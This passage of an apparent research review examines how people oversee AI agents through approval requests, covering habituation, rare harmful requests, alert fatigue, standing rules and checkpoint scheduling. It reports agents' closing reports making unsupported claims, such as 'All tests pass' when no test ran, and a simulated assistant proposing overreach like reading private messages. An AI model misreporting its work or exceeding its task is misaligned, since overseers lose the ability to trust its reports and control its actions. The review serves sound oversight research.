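For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the matching log entry and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log. Half the answers were wrong.

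Hedges' g, in the last column below, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
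| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The time saving is uncertain and applies only to errors that people caught. Across all judgements, people were just 12 seconds faster with the new interface. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected when they had only the ordinary log.

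The result for confidence is the most worrying, though it is based on only 11 missed errors with each interface, and the interval barely excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. They prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's account, so requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got ticks. Participants tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

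These participants had about five minutes per answer and unrestricted use of a browser, which is more than most reviewers have when an action is waiting for approval. A harness that puts ticks beside an approval request should use them only for facts it has verified, and should mark the agent's own claims as unverified.

### How well agents describe their own work

An agent's own claims deserve that caution. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' closing reports mention about one action in eleven. To measure this, they used a language model to extract the claims from each report, then linked each claim to at most one action in the log by matching file names and commands. When matching failed, they asked a model to find the link.

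A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so every report has to leave out a lot. When a model tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone, it scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports from sessions in which developers later changed the agent's code left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than reports from other sessions. Large omissions are therefore normal, and a reader can infer little from them about whether the work went wrong.

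Some reports also contained claims that the log did not support. One said "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the test files and never run a test. Another said the agent had pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no push command.

A human checker examined 99 claims that the matching rules couldn't settle and found no support in the log for 63 of them. The model had judged only 33 of the same claims unsupported. These were the harder claims to match, so 63 in 99 is not an estimate for reports in general. The gap between the human's count and the model's does suggest that a harness shouldn't rely on a second model to confirm what an agent claims.

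Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They turned the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L),

where C(R, X) is the share of the report's sequence that appears in the same order in X. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run it. It only reads and edits the file but reports all three steps. The report then matches the whole plan but two thirds of itself in the log, so Rep is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value means that the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

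Rep was positive in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions with all three records, and its median was zero. It rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. But some of this rise comes from how Rep is calculated, because Rep can't be positive when the log contains the whole plan in order, whatever the report contains. The correlation therefore overstates the evidence that agents rewrite their work to fit the plan.

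On average, agents skipped 27.7% of their planned steps. A typical plan listed six steps for a session of 59 actions, so someone who approves a plan has seen very little of what the agent will do. Yet experienced developers treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's actions, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

Claims that an agent writes in a request should also be checked against the log. If an agent asks to release a new version of a program and adds "All tests pass", the harness can search its log for a test run and show either the latest result or "No test run recorded in this session". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly suggest marking claimed outcomes that no logged action verified.

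### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

An accurate log helps a person see what the agent did, but a request may also include reasons for what the agent wants to do next. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested whether reasons help people reject bad advice. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test.

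A program suggested an answer to each question and showed how confident it was. Some participants also saw reasons for the answer, either as highlighted words or phrases in the reviews or as short written arguments for the logic questions. Bansal and colleagues selected questions on which the program was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

Showing people reasons did not significantly improve their accuracy on any of the tasks. With beer reviews, people got 89% right when they saw only the program's confidence and 88% when they also saw reasons for its suggestion. Reasons generally made people more likely to accept a suggestion whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

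The exception was book reviews, where people did about 5% better on the program's mistakes when they saw its reasons. Most people found those mistakes easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned to rely on the program less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing reasons for the opposite answer whenever the program was unsure. People then agreed less often with its uncertain suggestions, but their accuracy did not improve. In the review tasks, 18 of the 25 uncertain suggestions were correct, so extra doubt could easily do as much harm as good. Listing reasons to refuse beside every unusual approval request could similarly lower approval rates for legitimate actions as well as unsafe ones.

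### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations fail when checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they could lose by trusting the machine. A simple version of this idea is that a person checks a request when

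c < p × L,

where c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the request is wrong, and L is the loss from approving a wrong one. This assumes that the check would reveal the error.

Suppose the user thinks that one payment request in 200 is wrong. The expected loss from approving the plumber's $480 request without checking is then $2.40. If the user values their time at $30 an hour, spending five minutes to find last year's invoice costs $2.50, so it is reasonable to skip the check. If the harness shows the saved account number next to the new one, the check takes ten seconds and costs about 8 cents. A note that the new number came from a stranger's email gives the user even more reason to check, because it raises their estimate of the chance that the request is wrong.

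People don't do this arithmetic consciously, and their estimate of p may be badly wrong. L is also the loss as the reviewer sees it. An employee who approves payments from a company account may have little to lose personally, so a check well worth making for the company may not seem so to them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and others got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

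Highlighting the route led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares). It made no clear difference in the smaller mazes, which took less effort to solve unaided. Written directions were no better than no explanation, because people had to trace each step themselves. When the highlighting changed colour after the route crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong suggestions. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

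These results fit the account, as does the pattern in HAT-Lab, where the alert helped most on tasks that were quick to check. But the maze explanations had an unusual advantage, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible error. An agent's paragraph of reasons may contain no obvious error even if its conclusion is wrong. The most useful supporting material therefore makes a mistake easy to see, for example by showing two different account numbers side by side.

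Links to sources may discourage checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations, or a fluent style, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

### Making people think before they see the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a decision before they can rely on a quick judgement. Examples in medicine include checklists and pausing before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people online.

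Each person saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. In one forcing design, people made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

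The table shows which ingredient people removed when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and reasons shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing helped, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Over all the meals, people with and without forcing were about equally accurate (57% and 56%). Vasconcelos and colleagues note that forcing also made people less likely to follow correct suggestions. In an approval step, people would then approve fewer harmful actions but also refuse more safe ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no evidence that asking for a person's own judgement first works better than a delay.

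People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither difference was statistically significant, so the direct evidence that people dislike forcing is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Across designs, people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

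The benefits also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among other people, it rose from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing functions on the plans that AI systems write before a task. Their 214 participants received an AI's plan for a writing task and a draft based on it. Before reviewing the draft, some had to answer questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and another group had to do both.

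Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not make the work more mentally demanding, but users thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of question may be ineffective or even harmful. Accepting a poor draft had no consequences outside the study, so the result may not carry over to payments or deletions.

An approval request could use the same idea by asking for one detail that the user already knows. Before showing the agent's $480 payment, the harness could ask the user to pick the plumber from their saved contacts, then point out that the agent's account number doesn't match. This would take a few seconds and reveal the problem even if the user never read the agent's reasons. But the study by Buçinca and colleagues can't show whether people would still stop to think after several hundred requests,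 because each participant answered only 26 questions.

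## How repeated requests wear down attention

Several hundred approval requests can wear down a reviewer's attention in at least four ways. The reviewer may stop reading a screen that always looks the same, or may read it but expect nothing wrong because harmful requests are so rare. The reviewer may get tired after hours of work. The reviewer may also have learned that almost every action triggers a request, so a request is no sign of danger. Any of these can lead the reviewer to wrongly approve the same request, but each needs a different remedy.

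| Cause | What changes | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The reviewer stops looking closely at a familiar screen | Fewer requests, or a screen whose appearance changes |
| Rarity | The reviewer searches less and needs stronger evidence to refuse | Planted harmful requests |
| Long watch | The reviewer notices less as the session goes on | Breaks |
| False alarms | The reviewer learns that most requests are not worth reading | Requests that are more often about real risks |

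Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, and any of these causes could have contributed. Other experiments separate the causes better.

### Habituation to a familiar screen

People bring habits from other software to a new dialog. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested 12 versions of a typical consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to agree, although findings in social psychology had suggested that politeness would increase consent.

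Böhme and Köpsell think that constantly having to accept licence agreements had trained users to agree to anything that looked similar. An approval request that resembles a licence agreement could therefore get a reflexive "yes" the first time it appears. But their experiment included no harmful requests, so it measured how readily people agree, not how often they agree to something they should refuse.

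Habituation also starts quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, then fell further. It fell less when the warning's appearance changed each time.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured how attention to repeated warnings changed over a working week. On each of five days, 15 people lay in a scanner and viewed 260 images, including warnings that always looked the same and warnings that varied. Brain activity and eye movements both showed attention falling within each session and over the week. People's eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per viewing on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make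 up for the decline.

People who look less at a warning may still heed it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday, the students installed three apps on their own phones from an online store and ranked them. They were told to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and had to pass a quiz on those permissions before starting. They saw about five permission screens a day.

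At the start, students rejected 87% of the apps with a forbidden permission. After three weeks, students who always saw the same screen design rejected 55%, while those who saw a design that kept changing rejected 76%.

In the statistical model behind these results, each additional warning cut the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed screen and 1.2% with the changing one. The odds are the chance of rejecting the app divided by the chance of installing it. These small losses add up over the roughly 71 warnings a student saw in three weeks. From a starting point of 6.7 to 1 (an 87% chance of rejection), the odds would fall to about 1 to 1 with the fixed screen and 2.9 to 1 with the changing one, which is close to what happened.

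This is unusually clean evidence of habituation. More than a third of the screens contained a forbidden permission, so neither rarity nor false alarms can explain much of the decline, and a few screens a day would hardly tire anyone. Students who installed risky apps suffered no harm, and some may have decided that the danger was not real. That could explain part of the decline, but not the gap between the groups, because both had the same experience.

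Some people using agents see more requests in an hour than these students saw in three weeks. Spacing requests out may help, since the students' odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high after a day or more without warnings. But this evidence is weak, because the result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

Changing the words in a familiar dialog is not enough to make people look at it again. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its contents changed. Approval requests have the same weakness, because the window usually stays the same while the command inside it changes.

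Changing the appearance of requests also has drawbacks. The variations that best held people's attention in earlier brain scans included a warning symbol, a red background and movement. If a harness turns requests red at random, it can no longer use red to mark a payment to a new account. New colours also won't help a reviewer understand a request such as "Run python3 setup.py".

### Harmful requests are rare

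Even a reviewer who reads every request may miss harmful ones because they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly with pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

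Signal detection theory helps to explain what changes. It separates how well a person can tell harmful requests from safe ones, called sensitivity (d′), from how much evidence the person needs before refusing, called the criterion (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests the reviewer refuses, and F is the share of safe requests the reviewer refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

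The hypothetical reviewer who refuses 60% of harmful requests and 5% of safe ones has a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.7. If c rises to 1.2 and d′ stays the same, the reviewer refuses only 40% of harmful requests and under 2% of safe ones. The user would notice fewer mistaken refusals and might think the reviewer had improved.

Rarity seems to cause this kind of shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (Hedges' g = 1.80, 95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals and novices did not differ significantly in either respect.

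The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to show larger effects, which can mean that researchers left weaker results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of images, so the results are weaker evidence about a reviewer who faces one harmful request in 200.

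The shift was larger in studies that told people after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. People who approve an agent's commands often get similar feedback, because the command runs and nothing visibly goes wrong. They may see the same result even when the command secretly copied a password.

People also stop searching sooner when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that they look at fewer objects in each image and decide faster that it contains no threat. A reviewer may similarly stop reading a long request before reaching an important detail at the bottom.

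The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which even novices did not miss more targets when targets were rare, possibly because the task was easy. An approval request that makes a problem obvious, for example by placing two mismatched account numbers side by side, might similarly reduce the misses that rarity causes, though these experiments did not test approval requests.

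*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier remedies that did not remove the effect: making people wait before answering, showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at, and recording them on video. Adding a second person produced mixed results.

In another experiment, people chose the item that most resembled a target instead of deciding whether a target was present. This eliminated the effect, but it returned when they also had to decide whether the item they had chosen was a target. Asking a reviewer to pick the most suspicious of 20 pending actions could have the same problem, because the reviewer would still have to allow or refuse that action.

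Planted targets have worked better. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 people searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in about 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then added 50 displays with planted targets and showed people the answer after each one. Detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms.

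However, planted targets helped only with targets of the same kind. In another experiment, a group that saw planted examples of only one of the two letters got no better at finding the other. Planted payment requests might therefore do little to help a reviewer catch an agent that is about to leak a password. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also notes that when Wolfe and colleagues inserted bursts of frequent targets into a search task, people found more of the rare targets but raised more false alarms.

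*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Planted test requests make harmful requests seem more common, but they add to the reviewer's workload and could worsen habituation and fatigue, particularly if they look like every other request.

### Attention falls during a long watch

Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for occasional signals, began because radar operators missed signals during long shifts. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move in regular steps around a blank clock face and reporting its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

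Unlike a signal in Mackworth's task, an approval request waits for an answer, so a moment's inattention doesn't make the reviewer miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes a similar distinction between vigilance experiments, where signals are brief, and medical images, which stay on the screen until the viewer moves on. Mackworth's task is closer to following an agent live and trying to stop it before it does something wrong.

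A tired reviewer can still read carelessly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforced breaks, shared shifts and rotation between tasks, but it gives no figure for how long someone can review requests before needing a rest. These measures suit employees who review requests all day, but they are less useful to someone who answers a request every few minutes while doing other work, because interruptions may be more of a problem for that person than long hours of reviewing.

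Breaks may also reduce habituation, given the overnight recovery that Vance and colleagues found. But breaks don't make harmful requests any less rare, so a well-rested reviewer who has seen 500 harmless requests still has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

### When most requests are false alarms

An approval request should alert the reviewer to a possible danger, so a request about a plainly safe action is in effect a false alarm. Hospitals have long had this problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. A 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

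Like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, that range does not measure how often people made mistakes. Overriding an alert is correct if, for example, the patient has taken the two drugs together safely for years.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) gives a better idea of what causes alert fatigue. Primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. They also accepted fewer alerts when more of the alerts were repeats for the same patient. But the study found no sign that responses to a newly introduced alert declined over time, or that workload alone made a difference.

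This pattern differs from the steady decline among the students who installed apps. It suggests that clinicians were responding at least partly to how uninformative the alerts were. If so, changing an alert's appearance would make it harder to ignore without making it more useful. The better remedy is to raise precision, the share of alerts that concern a real problem.

For approval requests, precision is the share that deserve a refusal. In the example with 5 harmful requests among 1,000, it is 0.5%. If standing rules let 900 of the safe actions run without approval, 5 of the remaining 100 requests are harmful, and precision rises to 5%. This change addresses several causes of declining attention, because the reviewer has fewer requests to answer and harmful ones are less rare.

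An automated reviewer can undo part of this gain. Suppose it checks the remaining 100 requests, blocks 89% of the harmful ones, as auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment, and passes everything else to a person. On average, the person would see about 96 requests, of which 0.55 would be harmful, or about one in 170. That is almost as rare as at the start. The system is safer and the person has less to do, but the low-prevalence effect remains, and the harmful requests that get through may be the hardest to recognise.

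### Fewer requests can mean longer ones

A harness can also reduce the number of requests by combining related actions, as a staging copy does for changes to files. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this kind of batch review. But research on code review suggests that people find fewer problems when they have to read too much or too fast.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Faster reviews removed a smaller share of defects, even when they adjusted for developers' ability. A pace of 200 lines an hour or less was effective, but developers who kept to it still found only a little over half of the defects in their code.

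The size of a change also matters. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird studied about 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. The more files a change contained, the smaller the share of comments that were useful to its author. Neither study assigned reviewers a particular pace or size of change, so other differences between the projects or reviewers may explain part of the results.

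At 200 lines an hour, a staged change of 4,000 lines would take 20 hours to review. No one will spend that long on an approval request, so combining actions may replace many careless answers with one. But an approval request doesn't always need the detailed reading that finds defects in code. If the reviewer only has to check that the agent stayed within one folder, the harness can check all 4,000 lines and flag any changes outside it.

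### Does oversight erode the skills it needs?

A break can restore attention but not a skill that someone has stopped practising. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that this slower damage is already under way and that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails.

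The argument is plausible, but the paper presents no new data, and most of the evidence it cites concerns other kinds of work. A study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) comes closest to measuring lost skill directly. It looked at colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that could become cancer. After clinics introduced AI to help spot these growths, doctors working without it found at least one in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational and compared two periods, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the drop. It also measured how well doctors found growths themselves, not how well they judged a machine's proposals.

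Another study recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found weaker connectivity among those using a language model. The paper presents this as initial evidence of a cognitive downside. But weaker connectivity during writing doesn't show that people later became worse at checking an agent's work.

The paper also cites personal accounts, including a blog post by someone who found supervising a coding agent stultifying and an anonymous Reddit post. These show that some people find oversight tedious, not that they have lost any ability. None of this evidence compares how well the same people catch an agent's harmful actions before and after months of overseeing one. So there is some evidence that people can lose skills they hand over to AI, but the claim that approving an agent's actions causes such a loss is mostly inference.

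The consequences would also depend on the task. Losing programming skill could make someone a worse judge of code, since advanced programmers did much better in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. That loss might matter less for noticing a compromised agent, because expertise did not help with that in HAT-Lab.

The paper also argues that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work when training agents, a tired reviewer's quick approvals could reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries could then encourage even quicker approvals. The paper presents this as a potential feedback loop and does not measure it in a working agent.

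The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that authorising an agent's actions requires people to keep track of a whole plan, whereas a search engine gives them results to evaluate. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how well people will adapt with practice.

The paper recommends that people preserve their skills by regularly switching between doing the task with AI and doing it without. This could help an accountant remember what a suspicious invoice looks like, but it would not stop them from approving a payment request without reading it.

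## Choosing which actions to put before a person

People who used the ledger that Hossain and colleagues designed took a median of 33 seconds to answer a request. At that pace, a reviewer with 30 minutes a day can answer about 54 requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's approval requests present developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day, so some developers with 30 minutes a day could answer only a fraction of their requests.

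People can answer faster. One group in a study by Yan spent about nine seconds on each request, which would allow 200 requests in the same 30 minutes, but it approved two thirds of the requests that went beyond the agent's task. A designer therefore has to choose which actions to put before a person, and decide whether the others should run without approval, go to an automated reviewer or be blocked.

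### When a request is worth its cost

The rule below is a rough calculation of costs and benefits, and none of the studies discussed here proposed or tested it. Compared with letting an action run, asking a person is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is harmful | 0.01 |
| d | Chance that the reviewer refuses a harmful action | 0.5 |
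| L | Loss if a harmful action runs | $1,000 |
| c | Cost of the reviewer's attention | $1 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer refuses a safe action | 0.05 |
| V | Value lost when the reviewer refuses a safe action | $20 |

The left side is the average loss the reviewer prevents. The right side is the cost of the reviewer's attention plus the average value lost to mistaken refusals. In the example, asking prevents $5 of losses and costs $1.99, so it is worthwhile. If the reviewer catches only one harmful action in ten, asking prevents only $1 of losses and is no longer worthwhile. Asking breaks even if the reviewer catches about one in five, which is more than the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught.

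Forbidding the action is a third option, and can be the best when a mistake would be very expensive. If L rises to $5,000, then on average letting the action run loses about $30, asking the reviewer who catches half of harmful actions loses about $7, and forbidding the action loses nothing. If the reviewer catches nine in ten, asking is the best choice again.

The catch rate d also falls as requests multiply, so each extra request makes the others less useful. Suppose a reviewer answers 50 requests a day like the one in the example, and adding ten more of the same kind lowers d from 0.50 to 0.45. On their own, the ten new requests save about $25 more than they cost. But the reviewer now misses more of the harmful actions among the original 50, which costs another $25 and cancels the gain. If the new requests covered safer actions than the first 50, adding them would cause a net loss.

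Nobody knows p or L exactly for a given action, but a rough ranking is enough to improve on asking about everything. If more than 54 requests pass the test in a day, the reviewer should first see those with the largest net gain per second of review. A payment to a new account would come before a change to a file that the harness can restore.

### Where to check a long task

An agent working through a long task also has to stop at the right moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) look for the checkpoints that minimise the total time needed to finish a task correctly. They first watched eight people supervise real agents, and seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. When something was wrong, most participants went through the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from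 that point.

The model follows the same sequence. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [t_diagnose + t_correct + t_redo + T*(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. T*(j) is the expected time to finish from step j with the best choice of later checkpoints. Diagnosis covers the steps from i + 1 to m, and redoing covers those from m to j. If the agent gets each step right with probability q, the chance of no error is q^(j−i), and the chance that the first error comes at step m is q^(m−i−1) × (1 − q). A program finds the best schedule by working backwards from the final step, which is always checked.

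Widely spaced checks take less time overall, but an early mistake then leaves more steps to search and redo. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step if the agent got each step right 70% of the time or less. At 99%, one check at the end was enough. The best schedule also has checks further apart if each check takes longer, and closer together if redoing work takes longer.

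Zhou and colleagues make four assumptions: results are clearly right or wrong, users don't know the task well enough to skip steps when looking for an error, errors carry over into later steps, and verifying one step also verifies everything before it. In their model, a check also always reveals an error if there is one. That is optimistic, since the people they watched missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

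In the main study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. Each person did every task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

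The average saving could be quite different in practice. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, but at the model's accuracy rates, about a third of such tasks would contain none, and checkpoints would only slow those down. On the other hand, the study spread errors across the task, while in the model first errors tend to come early, where checkpoints help most. The accuracy rates also match benchmarks published in 2024, and a more reliable agent needs fewer checks.

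The model's main limitation for approval requests is that it counts only time, so it treats an email to the wrong person as just a step to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding other factors, such as money and risk, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. People's own sense of where to check isn't a reliable guide. Many participants thought filling a shopping cart was too trivial to need several checks, but agents often failed at it.

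Choosing more carefully which actions to show people may not make them better at responding to those actions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared strategies for overseeing agents that operate a computer. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, the choice of strategy affected users' exposure to problematic actions more than their ability to correct them. If that holds for approval requests, designers have to treat selecting requests and making them easier to judge as separate problems.

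### Standing rules that postpone the decision

A standing rule saves attention only if it decides some actions in advance, and Yan tested whether people write such rules. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach.

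Yan compared three designs. In the first, 34 people approved or refused every action. In the second, which had 44 people, an automated reviewer allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10 to the person. In the third, 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without an approval request.

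| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Most of the required actions went ahead in all three designs. After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with the automated reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not clearly save time, though they might have in a longer trial, since people write them only once.

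The rules offered little protection because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant proposed 245 overreach actions across the 35 participants. The "ask" rules sent 199 of these to participants, who approved 133. "Allow" rules let another 15 run, and "never" rules blocked 31. Participants therefore personally approved about 90% of the overreach actions that went through.

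They also approved more of the requests they saw than people in the other two groups did, and this was true of every overreach action:

| Share of requests approved | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
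| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Part of this difference may arise because anyone who had chosen "never" for private information was not asked about private messages, so the people who were asked may have been more permissive to begin with. This difference in who was asked can't explain the overall result, because the 39.6% also counts actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already been careful, but the study can't show why they approved more.

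A "never" rule would have worked well for private information, because both actions in that category were overreach. But only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They had good reason to hesitate, because they didn't know which actions would come up that day. Choosing "never" for all four categories would have blocked 6 of the 11 required actions, including the airport ride that the user had requested.

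People sometimes approved actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Before the task, Yan asked them whether an assistant should ever do various things, such as read their private messages. In 56 cases, someone answered "never", then set an "ask" rule and later received a request to do that thing. They approved 24 of these requests.

The 53.9% for the automated reviewer also measures people's decisions, because the model passed all seven overreach actions to the person. People in this group saw eight fewer routine requests than those who decided on everything, but they blocked no more overreach. The study had only 18 actions, so it was too short to measure how fewer requests might help someone who reviews them all day.

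Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, which left only 16 usable participants with standing rules, and then recruited more for that design alone, bringing the number to 35. These later recruits might have differed from the others, but leaving them out makes the rules look worse, at 25.0 points behind approving every action and 19.0 points behind the automated reviewer. The more important limitation is that participants had no real money or messages at stake.

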